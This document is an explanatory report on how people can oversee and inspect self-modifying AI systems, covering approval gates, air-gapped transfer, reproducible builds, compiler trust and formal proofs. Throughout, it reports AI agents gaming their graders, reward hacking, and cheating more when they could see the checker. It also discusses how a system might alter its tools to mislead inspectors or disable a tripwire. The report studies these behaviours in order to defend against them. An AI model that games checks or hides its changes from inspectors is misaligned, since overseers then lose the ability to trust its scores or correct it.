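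One run produced 80 new agents in about two weeks. The agents gained more precise tools for editing files and began making several attempts at a task and choosing the best one. These changes also improved results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used in the run. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

The archive accepts any new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The best agent's ancestors included two that had done worse than the versions before them, and a comparison system that always built on its latest version made less progress. A gate that accepts only immediate improvements may therefore be safer, but it also reduces performance somewhat. The archive also allows rollback, since it keeps every accepted version and a record of how each was produced.

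Zhang and colleagues list human oversight among their precautions, and they monitored the agents' scores and code changes. But test results determined which agents entered the archive, and no change had to wait for human approval. The researchers kept the part of the program that managed the archive fixed only because evolving it would have taken too much computing power, and they hope later versions will be able to edit it.

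A side experiment shows the danger of judging by score alone. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent earned the maximum score of 2.0 by defeating the check without fixing the fault, while the best solution that did not cheat scored 1.67. An automatic gate comparing the two scores would have selected the cheating agent. The researchers also found that agents cheated more often when they could see the code that checked them.

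Later systems made more of the process open to change. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine followed the Darwin Gödel Machine and introduced a new measure for guiding evolution. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that this measure combines the performance of all an agent's descendants. This is reasonable for a search but makes human approval harder, because if a change's value shows only in later generations, a reviewer judging it when it is proposed has incomplete evidence.

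*Hyperagents* (2026) describes a further version that can also edit the mechanism that proposes improvements. The researchers ran it in a sandbox, oversaw the experiments and hid the final test tasks from the agents. They acknowledged that hiding these tasks did not stop agents from gaming the scores used during the run. They also warned that such systems could evolve faster than people can oversee them, and that current safeguards might become unworkable as the systems grow more capable.

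In AIDE², an outer loop rewrites the research agent, which then works on a range of AI research tasks. The system approves the rewrite only if the new agent beats the current one on data that neither has seen. A later review, *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), reports that the rate of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the intended task, fell from 55% to 32% over the run.

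Hidden grading probably helped, because a trick that works only on the visible score gains the agent nothing on the hidden one. But a 32% rate is still far too high to accept the agent's visible scores without checking them.

### The Infinity Machine's gate

Ganesan, an independent researcher, divided the Infinity Machine into two parts. The "genome" holds everything the system may change about itself. The "kernel" holds the graders, the hidden data, the spending limits and the version history, and the agents cannot write to it. The kernel also keeps its own record of what the agents do, so it doesn't rely on their reports.

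This division gives a practical answer to Yampolskiy's question about unchanging parts. Anything that would let the system change its own grade has to stay fixed.

A proposed change to the genome goes through four checks:

1. The change may affect at most 12 files, all in the genome, and every kernel file must remain identical to the last byte.
2. The new version's score may not fall by more than 0.03, either on the tasks used for development or on a separate set held back for testing.
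3. The new version may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current one.
4. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the change waits for a person to review it.

The last check flags very large gains as possible problems, since a broken or gamed test can produce them. Operators can also roll back any version the gate accepts.

In October 2026, the gate tested one change, which consisted of four pieces of advice that the system had drawn from 16 of its earlier runs, such as checking which searches previous runs had already tried. The average score on the development tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944, and the score on the held-back tasks stayed at 1.000. But the gate rejected the change because the cost more than doubled, from $2.72 to $5.50.

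The Infinity Machine produced new results, including four advances on open problems in quantum information, but it used the genome it started with. Ganesan found no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems. Ganesan made the most consequential changes to the program by hand. The single rejection shows that the cost limit works, but it provides little evidence about whether the rest of the gate works.

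The rule for large gains was never really tested. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the current version already averaged 0.927 on one set of tasks and 1.000 on the other, so no change could have raised either average by the 0.3 needed to trigger human review under this rule. Such a threshold is useful only if the starting scores are low enough for a suspiciously large gain to be possible.

Keeping the graders in the kernel did not stop agents from exploiting lenient scoring rules. Agents working on research problems did so four times, usually within a single round. In two of these cases, they had described what they were doing in their notes or reports before Ganesan found it in the scores. Ganesan concluded that reading the notebooks is an easy way to detect the problem, though it depends on the agents being candid. Ganesan saw no attempts to escape the sandbox or read hidden data but did not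 search the records systematically, so the study gives no rate for such attempts.

### Approving every change or only the exceptions

If an AI system needs a person to improve it, that person can judge each change and object to something that nobody thought to test. The forum post *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* uses this argument to support a moratorium on AI systems that improve themselves or train other AI systems without a person involved.

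The post also lists several weaknesses in the idea. Someone could combine two systems that each need a person into one that needs nobody. A system whose weights never change may still change its behaviour through its memory. A system that people improve step by step can still become dangerous. The post's estimate that a moratorium would make the world perhaps 20% safer is a guess, but its point about judgement holds for any approval process.

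The usual objection to reviewing everything is that people stop paying attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls this "approval fatigue", in which users who get too many requests approve them by reflex. It proposes sorting an agent's actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do. Rules block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest.

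The Infinity Machine's gate applies much the same idea to self-modification. It blocks any change to the kernel, accepts ordinary changes that pass the tests and sends only the outliers to a person. Yudkowsky's counter also involves a person only in exceptional cases, but it is based on how many changes have built up. Both methods would miss a small, harmful change that arrived at a normal pace and raised the score slightly.

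Approval fatigue is also less of a problem for the existing research systems than it first appears. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced fewer than six new agents a day, and AIDE² accepted less than one change a day, so one or two people could probably have reviewed every change before the system continued. Reviewing every change may be impractical at the large laboratories, where AI systems write most of the code, but small projects don't need to rely on approval by exception.

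Developers can also reduce the burden by choosing when changes take effect. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes an AI research program that searched for solutions for hours or days at a time. The program and its scoring stayed fixed during each search. People interacted with the work through a second program, which could read the first one's code, settings and records at any time. This gives people a natural stopping point between searches, and they know that a single version of the program produced all the results from a given search.

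*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reserving human review for when a change becomes permanent. An agent can write a new skill and test it in a sandbox. If the skill passes, it moves to a staging area, where a person decides whether to add it to the library that the agent uses in real work. The library records the time and author of every change, so operators can restore any earlier state. The guide calls changes to model weights too risky for this process and advises against allowing them in production systems.

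This staged approach seems the most sensible compromise for scaffold changes. It lets the system try many ideas with little effort, while a person sees only those that have passed the tests. It still relies heavily on the tests, since a person who sees only successful changes may come to assume that a passing score is enough to justify approval.

### What automatic approval misses

An automatic gate can apply a test but can't easily check whether the test measures the right thing, as one of the Infinity Machine's three fully autonomous runs shows. Normally, a person must approve any grader that an agent writes. In autonomous mode, software approves the grader after checking it on known cases and asking another agent to attack it. A separate agent later checks the final answer without seeing the grader.

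The task was to find a sorting network with fewer comparisons than the record of 180. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The agent that wrote the task reversed the scoring scale, so a network with 186 comparisons received the top score of 1.0, the record received 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have received 0.364.

None of the checks caught the mistake. They showed that the grader accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, but not that it ranked better networks higher. The agent that attacked the grader described the scale its author had intended, not the one the program would calculate. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that two figures disagreed but did not work out why. The run found no improvement on the record, so the error did no harm. If it had found one, the system would not have reported it.

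Ganesan made the same mistake when setting up a chip-design task but noticed it and cancelled the run before any agent had started. One case can't show that people are generally better at catching such errors, but it does show how a person can help, because someone who knows what the score is for can see that it rewards the wrong results.

The automatic checks did have some successes. In the first autonomous run, the attacking agent found that the supposed record was out of date, which kept the system from announcing a false discovery. Automatic review works well as an extra check, and the evidence against it applies mainly to using it alone.

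An automatic gate also has to reduce a judgement about value to a fixed number. The Infinity Machine's rejected change produced a gain of 0.017 and doubled the cost. Ganesan thought a person should decide whether this was worthwhile, but the gate had already rejected the change because the cost increase exceeded its limit of 1.5 times.

Tests can also be too narrow. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) examined a gate that replays earlier cases before it lets an agent keep a change. Of 383 changes the gate rejected after replay, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but made some protected behaviour worse. A gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted all 211. The gate checked no more than two protected cases each time, so it probably missed other side effects.

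Even a well-chosen test can pass a useless change by luck, and the more changes a system proposes, the more likely this becomes. If a test wrongly accepts one useless change in twenty, 100 useless proposals will produce about five acceptances. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a statistical gate that limits this risk over an endless series of proposals, even if the system may exploit any remaining room for error. The gate addresses luck, but it would not have helped with the reversed score, because it would still have been measuring the wrong thing.

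An approval can quickly become out of date, whoever grants it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a self-modifying agent may change between being authorised and taking its next action. If a coding agent installs a software package, it can then do anything the package can do. The approval was for an agent with fewer abilities than the one now running. The halt in the development cycle avoids this problem only if the system can't change between approval and restart.

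Approving changes one at a time can miss problems that build up across changes, even when the reviewers are human. In the Self-Healing Harness study, performance declined as individually approved changes accumulated. Yampolskiy had raised a similar concern in 2015, that bugs too minor to detect could build up over generations until the system broke down or began to misjudge its own successors.

Rollback works well when one change causes an obvious fault, because developers can restore the version before it. It is much less useful when performance slips gradually over dozens of approved changes, since no single version is clearly the last good one. The gate in the Self-Healing Harness study therefore tests each new change and also re-tests all the accepted changes together.

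## Moving code to a separate machine for inspection

Halting a self-modifying system gives inspectors a fixed version to examine, but its files are still on machines that the system has used and may have altered. If it has changed the operating system or the program that displays files, inspectors working on those machines could see harmless code in place of the real code. *The AGI Containment Problem* requires accurate logs partly for this reason. It also warns that common debuggers, which developers use to look inside a running program, may have flaws that a malicious program could exploit.

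Moving code to a separate machine for inspection helps only if the suspect software doesn't make the copy. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, advised reviewers to view source code on a separate trusted system if the original machine might not show the real files. He also warned against letting a suspect system copy its own files, and suggested taking them from a read-only disc or an inactive hard drive. For an AI cluster, this would mean shutting the machines down and reading their drives from another computer.

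### What staff copy and how they check it

Inspectors need both the source code and the build instructions, which specify the tools and versions that turn the source into a finished program. Without these instructions, they can't check that the source they read produces the program that runs. If the system has retrained itself, inspectors also need the new weights, along with the training code, data and settings that produced them. They also need logs that show what the system did between stops.

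Staff can check each copy with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash, so staff calculate the hash before and after the transfer. If the two match, the file has not changed on the way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends this check for files that people carry to or from industrial control systems in *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025).

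A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the first hash was calculated. If a compromised machine supplied a false file and calculated its hash, the copy's hash would still match. The first hash therefore has to come from a machine that the system could not have altered.

Inspectors also need to know where a file came from and who handled it. A digital signature helps because it ties a file to the holder of a secret key. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, wrote its *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) for official networks. The guidelines require a trusted person or system to review, authorise and sign any data that leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. Staff also log who authorised each transfer, what moved, where it went, and when, why and how.

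On these highly classified systems, staff check the full transfer log at least once a month. That would probably be too slow for an AI system that stops every day, since about 30 transfers could happen before anyone noticed a suspicious pattern.

### One-way transfer

Whatever carries a file out of the cluster could also carry something back in. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for media* (2026) therefore strongly encourage organisations to use write-once media, such as finalised compact discs, to move files between systems with different security levels. The receiving machine can read such a disc but can't write to it. If write-once media are unsuitable, the receiving machine should have a device that blocks writing. Because these devices can fail or be compromised, staff should still wipe rewritable media after each transfer.

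Discs are practical for source code but awkward for weights. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, or ten 100-gigabyte discs. For files this large, a data diode, a hardware device that lets data flow in only one direction, may be more convenient. Since the receiving machine can't send back a request for a damaged file, staff need hashes to check whether everything arrived intact.

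According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), diodes make it harder for an attacker to break in and then take data out along the same path. If a diode points from the cluster to the inspection machine, a compromised inspection machine can't use that link to send instructions or stolen information to the AI system. But harmful files can still leave the cluster through the diode. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019) also cautioned that securing a link between networks takes more than installing a diode.

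Developers will sometimes need to move files the other way, for example to install a security update or restore an earlier version. For links to its most sensitive networks, the Directorate requires separate inward and outward paths, each with its own independent security checks, so a fault in the checks on one path need not affect the other path.

### Every transfer crosses the gap

Each transfer briefly opens a route across the air gap. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian uranium enrichment plant, almost certainly after someone carried it in on removable media.

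Moving code to a separate machine at every stop conflicts with the case for frequent stops and small changes. Daily stops would mean at least 365 transfers a year, compared with 12 for monthly stops. Developers could reduce transfers across the air gap by keeping the inspection machine inside the isolated area, but any files that external reviewers wanted to examine elsewhere would still have to leave.

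Under government guidance, staff should treat incoming files as possible attacks, scan them, and quarantine any that fail until someone has reviewed them. At a gateway, a controlled link between networks, filters should accept only approved file types, check that each file has the correct format, and scan it with several antivirus programs. They should also run incoming programs in a sandbox to look for suspicious behaviour, and block anything they can't inspect.

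These checks are only partly suited to AI artefacts. Antivirus programs are best at recognising known malware, which code newly written by an AI system may not resemble. A weights file can have the right format even if nobody knows what the weights do. The Directorate's checks on outgoing files look for keywords and classification markings, which helps to prevent leaks of secrets but provides no evidence that a program is safe. Developers would still need to assume that a file could be harmful even if it passed every check.

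The inspection machine should not carry anything over from one inspection to the next. If one version's files compromised the machine, it could mislead inspectors about every later version. NIST recommends scanning portable media before and after use and reformatting them before using them with different equipment. Wheeler went further for machines that check compilers, saying that staff should ideally rebuild them from trustworthy media, keep them off external networks and run only the programs needed for the check.

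Wiping a drive can leave data behind. Flash memory, used in USB drives and most modern laptops, spreads data across its storage to reduce wear, so overwriting it can miss some areas. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore requires at least two complete overwrites, and even then SECRET and TOP SECRET flash media keep their classification. These rules mainly guard against someone recovering old data, but leftover data is also a problem for inspectors who want to start with a clean machine. Replacing the storage is safer, although it doesn't deal with changes to other hardware.

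### Is the inspected code the code that runs?

Even a perfect copy of the source code may not show what the computer is running. For many programming languages, a program called a compiler translates the source code that people read and write into an executable, the file that the computer runs. Inspectors who approve the source code rely on the compiler to have translated it faithfully.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that a corrupted compiler can add behaviour that appears nowhere in the source code and pass the corruption on to later versions of itself. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" makes untrusted code safe to use. The problem extends to other programs that process code and to instructions built into hardware, where he expected tampering to be even harder to detect. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through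 Diverse Double-Compiling*, reported that Thompson had tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed, and that his demonstration also misled a tool for examining executables.

How much this matters for a self-modifying system depends on what the system can change. Many AI scaffolds are written in languages such as Python, where a program called an interpreter works directly from the source code, so there is no separate executable of the scaffold in which to hide a change. But the interpreter is usually a compiled program itself, so inspectors still need to know that it came from a trustworthy source and that the system could not replace it.

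#### Reproducible builds

The most widely used defence is to build the program again elsewhere. A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and supporting software always produce bit-for-bit identical files on any machine. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) explains how independent builders can then compile the same source and compare hashes. If one builder's machine is compromised, its hash will differ from the others. In one version, users trust the hash that a majority of builders report.

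A review of source code alone can miss malicious code that is added during the build. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, attackers added malicious code to a company's software this way, which led to a serious data breach at several branches of the US government.

Making builds reproducible takes a lot of work, because many harmless details can change the result. The most common is the date, which many tools write into the files they produce. Developers of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, tested each package by building it twice under different conditions, with the second computer's clock set 18 months ahead. By 2021, after seven years of work, they could reproduce over 95% of more than 30,000 packages.

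That is strong evidence that the method works at scale, but the remaining packages show why a mismatch does not prove tampering. Comparing hashes reveals a difference immediately, but finding its cause can be extremely difficult. If a self-modifying system often changed its own build process, inspectors could spend much of their time investigating harmless mismatches.

The method also needs people who repeat the builds. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that reproducibility alone does nothing for users, and that very few independent verifiers exist. F-Droid, an Android app store, is one exception. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) describes a separate server that tests every app after publication, including those F-Droid has already checked.

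An AI company is unlikely to publish its source code for anyone to rebuild. Wheeler suggested that trusted organisations check private code and publish only the hashes of the source and the executable, which could suit such a company. The company would still have to send its code to the outside organisation or let that organisation work on site.

#### Diverse double-compiling

Independent rebuilding can miss a corrupted compiler. If all the builders use the same one, they can all produce the same corrupted program, and their hashes will match. Wheeler addressed this with diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler to check the first. It also requires the source code of the suspect compiler's "parent", the compiler that supposedly built it, which is often an earlier version.

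1. The reviewer compiles the parent's source code with a different, trusted compiler.
2. The reviewer uses the resulting program to compile the suspect compiler's source code.
3. The reviewer compares the final result with the suspect compiler's executable, bit for bit.

If *c*(*s*, *X*) is the result of compiling source code *s* with compiler *X*, the final result is *c*(*s*ₐ, *c*(*s*ₚ, *T*)), where *s*ₐ is the suspect compiler's source code, *s*ₚ is its parent's and *T* is the trusted compiler.

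The program from the first step will usually differ from the original parent, since a different compiler produced it. But both follow the same source code, so they should translate other programs the same way. When each compiles the suspect compiler's source, the results should be identical. If they are, the suspect executable matches its source code.

Wheeler formally proved this and tested the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one. The largest was GCC, a widely used industrial compiler. After he corrected its build process, the result was identical to the original.

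The proof assumes that the trusted compiler interprets the parent's source code correctly and that the parent always gives the same output for the same input. The trusted compiler may be slow, faulty or malicious, provided that no fault or malicious code in it affects this particular result. The reviewer also needs a trustworthy computer and a trustworthy way to compare the files. If an AI system had modified both compilers, the developers could no longer treat one as an independent check on the other.

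Wheeler also warned that a malicious change in just one version of a compiler's source can affect later executables even after the change is gone from the source. Reviewers who compare only the first and last versions would miss it. He recommended checking every release before anyone uses it to compile other programs, or at least checking at unpredictable times. Inspectors of a system that modifies its own build tools therefore need every version since the last stop, even if the latest source looks clean.

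*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) recommends another defence against corrupted compilers, called bootstrappable builds. Developers start with a program small enough for people to check, then use each tool to build a slightly larger one until they have a full compiler. The paper also notes that verifiers' own software should be reproducible, which remains an unsolved problem.

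The methods detect changes at different points between the source code and the inspector:

| Where the change occurs | What can detect it |
|---|---|
| In a file on its way to the inspection machine | Comparing hashes |
| In an executable from one compromised build machine | Rebuilding on independent machines |
| In a compiler that all the builders share | Diverse double-compiling |
| In the source code | None of these methods, so inspectors have to find it by reading or testing the code |

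### Applying these checks to AI

Hashes and exact comparisons work on a weights file just as they do on any other file. Websites that distribute AI models commonly list hashes for large files, and the Infinity Machine's gate requires its protected files to stay byte-for-byte identical. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, which records how each version was produced, is a simple form of provenance.

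Most of the other steps come from ordinary computer security. The transfer guidance was written for government and industrial networks, the best evidence for reproducible builds comes from Linux, and Wheeler tested his method on compilers. The four self-modifying research systems did not depend on an air gap, so they do not show how well developers could move code across one.

Inspectors also need to confirm that the system restarts from the version they approved. *The AGI Containment Problem* proposed, as future work, a tool that would examine a paused or running virtual machine and report any code not on an approved list. For a self-modifying system, the list would be accurate at the restart but out of date as soon as the system wrote and ran new code.

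Weights are the hardest artefact to trace back to their source. Training resembles a build that turns code and data into weights, so the equivalent check would be to repeat the training and compare the results. Lamb and Zacchiroli listed random choices and the order in which parallel tasks finish among the reasons that ordinary builds differ. Large training runs involve both, across thousands of chips. Even if developers eliminated both, a full repeat would use about as much computing power as the original run. A perfect match would show only that the weights came from the stated code and data.

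## What inspectors can establish about a changed program

Once inspectors have a faithful copy of the new version, they have to work out what it will do. A simple search can answer some questions about the program's text, such as whether it contains a command for deleting files. But safety mostly depends on the program's behaviour, such as whether it will ever delete a file it should keep. A text search can't settle this, because the program may contain a delete command it never reaches, or it may assemble the command while it runs, so that the search finds nothing.

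### Why no test for harm can be perfect

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Rice's theorem holds however fast the computer is and however long the test runs, as long as the test has to finish eventually.

The theorem generalises the halting problem, the task of predicting whether a program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this for every program and input. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted. It would run forever if predicted to stop and stop if predicted to run forever, so the predictor would be wrong either way.

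Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used the halting problem to show that a perfect test for harm is impossible:

1. Suppose a test exists that always finishes and correctly reports whether any given program, with any given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input. T only calculates, with no effect on the outside world, so running it harms nobody.
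3. Write a new program that runs T on that input and, if T ever stops, carries out a harmful action.
4. The new program harms people exactly when T stops.
5. The test for harm, applied to the new program, would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since T could be any program, the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

They concluded that perfect containment is also impossible, because a system that blocks every harmful run and allows every harmless one needs this test. That step assumes that the contained AI can run any program on any input and can take at least one harmful action. They had superintelligence in mind, but a much weaker system that writes and runs its own code nearly meets the first condition.

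Even a short, easy-to-read program can be unpredictable. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) described one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸. An inspector could understand every line of this program and still not know whether it will ever take the forbidden action.

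Pérez-Acle also showed that the limit affects some safety rules more than others.

| Rule for the program | Can a check confirm every violation? | Can a check confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never take a forbidden action | Yes, by running the program until it happens | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

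A record of a run can prove that the program took a forbidden action, but no record, however long, can rule out a first violation at the next step. Secrecy is harder to check because inspectors have to compare runs with different secrets. If the program publishes something in one run and nothing in the other, an observer can't tell whether the silent run has finished or is just slow. An observer also can't tell whether an unanswered request will ever be answered.

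Real computers have limited memory, and developers can limit how long a program runs, so developers can in principle settle these questions by running the program for the whole time allowed. Pérez-Acle proved that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

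In a small experiment, Pérez-Acle wrote such an opponent for each of eight checkers and tried eight time limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran its opponent for the whole limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that searched the code for the forbidden command and one that ran its opponent for half the limit, were always wrong. Reading code before it runs can therefore save time only if inspectors sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

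### Rejecting what nobody can verify

The best reply to the impossibility proofs is that inspectors can decline to say whether a program is harmful. As *On Controllability of AI* (2020) pointed out, the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues holds only for arbitrary programs. An inspector can reject a program simply because nobody has shown it to be safe, without showing that it is harmful.

Pérez-Acle stated exactly what this approach requires. Let *P* be the set of safe programs, *O* the programs the inspector must approve for the project to be useful, and *A* the programs the inspector approves. The inspector succeeds if *O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*, which means that *A* includes everything in *O* and nothing outside *P*. The inspector may reject safe programs that are outside *O*. The verifier for eBPF, which lets people add small programs to the core of an operating system, already works this way, admitting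 only programs it can prove safe.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, proposed building systems to be verifiable from the start. Developers would begin with a few components and operations that they have proved to have the property they want, and could then combine these into an unlimited number of systems that all have it. Because safety would be part of the design, inspectors wouldn't have to look for it afterwards in a program of unknown structure.

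The drawback is that inspectors reject some safe programs. Some of these rejections don't matter because nobody would want to use the program. For example, a program might run the inspector's checker on itself and misbehave only if the checker approves it. A reliable checker can never approve this program, so the program never misbehaves even though the checker rejects it.

Rejecting ordinary programs is a more serious drawback. Pérez-Acle tested very simple approval rules on every possible machine of a few small sizes. A rule that rejected any machine containing a forbidden action, even one it could never reach, approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states but only 47.3% of those with five. A similar rule for secrecy approved 35.3% and 10.9%, respectively. These are abstract machines and crude rules, so the percentages don't apply to real software, but they suggest that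 a simple rule rejects a larger share of safe programs as programs become more complicated.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted programs and rejected them. They acknowledged that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a requirement, works for restricted tasks such as train scheduling. But they thought a superintelligence would be useful only if it could run any program and take in the state of the world, and formal verification would not work on such a system.

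This objection is reasonable when applied to verifying a whole superintelligence, but less so when applied to inspecting one batch of changes. Developers can require the system to write its changes in a restricted form and reject anything else. The resulting loss of performance would have to be measured, since it can't be derived from a theorem about all possible programs. Alfonseca and colleagues also accepted that approximate checks are possible, with an error rate that can be very small but never zero.

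A similar limit applies to judging whether a change is an improvement. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof uses a new version of the program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't remove the limit. Keeping the gate's code secret makes such a version harder to build, but a system that sees which changes pass can gradually learn to predict the gate's decisions.

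Moser and colleagues noted that their theorem does not cover a gate that relies on a person's judgement, since a person is not a program that always finishes. However, Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber, working under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. An inspector who only works through a fixed checklist therefore has no advantage over software that applies the same checklist. Inspectors help most when they notice something that nobody thought to put on the list.

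### Programs that carry their own proofs

If inspectors reject everything they can't verify, they will reject most changes unless someone supplies evidence. Proof-carrying code gives that job to the program's author. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, developed it so that an operating system could safely run code from a source it didn't trust:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which sets out what the program may do and what will be true when it starts.
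2. The author writes the program and a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiver's software calculates, from the program itself, a logical statement that has to be true for the program to be safe.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this exact statement.
5. If it does, the receiver runs the program without any further checks.

In one of their examples, the operating system keeps a table in which each user's entry contains a tag and some data. The user's program may read both, but it may change the data only if the tag is not zero. To build the logical statement, the software works backwards from the end of the program and adds a condition for every instruction that reads or writes memory. For an instruction that changes the data, the condition is that writing there is allowed. The author can prove this if the program checks the tag first and skips the instruction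 when the tag is zero.

If someone later removes that test, the calculated statement changes, the old proof no longer matches it, and the checker rejects the program. An altered program can pass only if it still obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select network messages. Each filter's proof was checked once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran faster than those made safe by other methods. Their tools wrote all the proofs automatically, but the filters had no loops. A loop requires the author to state a condition that stays true on every pass. Necula and Lee called producing the proofs the main practical difficulty, since no tool can do it automatically for every program.

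Proof-carrying code suits the inspection of self-modifying systems because it works even if the code's author is completely untrustworthy. Necula explained in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the receiver has to trust only the checker and the safety policy. Inspectors wouldn't need to follow clever code or believe the system's own account of it. If the system could write formal proofs, it could also do the work that Necula and Lee found hardest.

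The proof applies to the executable rather than the source code, which also helps against the corrupted compilers that Thompson described. The checker will reject instructions that violate the policy, even if a compiler added them. Inspectors would still need a trustworthy checker on a machine that the system had never been able to change.

### Proof before self-modification

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical self-modifying system with the proof requirement built in. Its starting program has one part that interacts with the outside world and another that searches for proofs. The search begins with axioms, or assumptions, about the hardware, the environment, the starting program and the rewards the machine receives.

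The machine's aim at time *t* is to maximise *u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)], where *r* is the reward at each moment, *T* is the end of the machine's life and E is the expected value. The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives a higher *u* than keeping the current one. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new program, which can replace any of the machine's code, including the proof searcher.

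If the machine keeps its current program, it can search for longer and may find a better one. A valid proof therefore has to show that switching now is better than waiting. This is why Schmidhuber could show that each switch is the best one available, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. Moser and colleagues showed that any gate that requires proof misses infinitely many real improvements. Developers now routinely accept unproved changes because they do well in tests, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains came from such changes. This makes it hard to accept Schmidhuber's view that the limitation shouldn't worry anyone because people can't do much without a proof either.

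The machine's proofs are also about reward, which is not the same as safety. If switching off a tripwire would increase the expected reward, the machine could prove this and switch it off. To prevent this, a developer would have to include the tripwire in the definition of reward or require a separate proof about it.

#### Löb's obstacle

A system that relies on proofs also has trouble trusting a successor that reasons the same way, because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. The theorem applies to any consistent set of axioms and rules, *S*, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. *S* can prove "if *S* can prove *A*, then *A* is true" only for statements *A* that it can already prove, so it can't give a general guarantee of its own reliability.

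*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) explains the consequences with an example adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. A machine may take some action only after it has verified statement *A*. It builds an assistant that also reasons in *S*, and the assistant reports that it has proved *A*. This establishes that *S* can prove *A*, but the machine can't conclude that *A* is true, because that would require the guarantee that *S* can't provide. It has to get the proof from the assistant and check every line, even though the check is certain to succeed.

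The same thing happens when a system designs its successor. The system could justify the successor's actions by showing that the successor will act only on what it has proved and that whatever it proves is true. But if both use *S*, the system can't establish the second claim. It can't check each proof either, because the successor hasn't written its proofs yet.

A simple repair is to let the machine act when it has proved that *A* is provable, even if it hasn't proved *A* itself. Weaver showed that this solves the problem with the assistant but leaves other problems. For instance, the machine may prove that each of infinitely many cases is provable and still be unable to prove that they all hold.

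Weaver's solution adds the concept of an "assertible" statement, one with a perfect rational justification. The machine can always infer "*A* is assertible" from *A*, but it has no general rule for the reverse. This restriction lets it prove, without contradicting itself, that everything it proves is assertible, and its developers can allow it to act on assertible statements. A later paper, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into Löb's obstacle and proposed two that avoid it.

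The practical importance of this depends on how much real systems will rely on proofs. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs because a system that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. It must therefore reason about the successor in general terms, and formal proof seemed the best available model of such reasoning.

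Löb's obstacle is a much smaller problem for outside inspection. Inspectors with a fixed checker can check every line of every proof, which Weaver's machine tried to avoid. In Necula and Lee's work, this checking took a few milliseconds. The obstacle returns if inspectors stop checking individual proofs and ask the system to show that its successor's reasoning is reliable in general. This is a good reason to keep the checker outside the part that the system can change, as the Infinity Machine does with its graders.

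### What a proof leaves out

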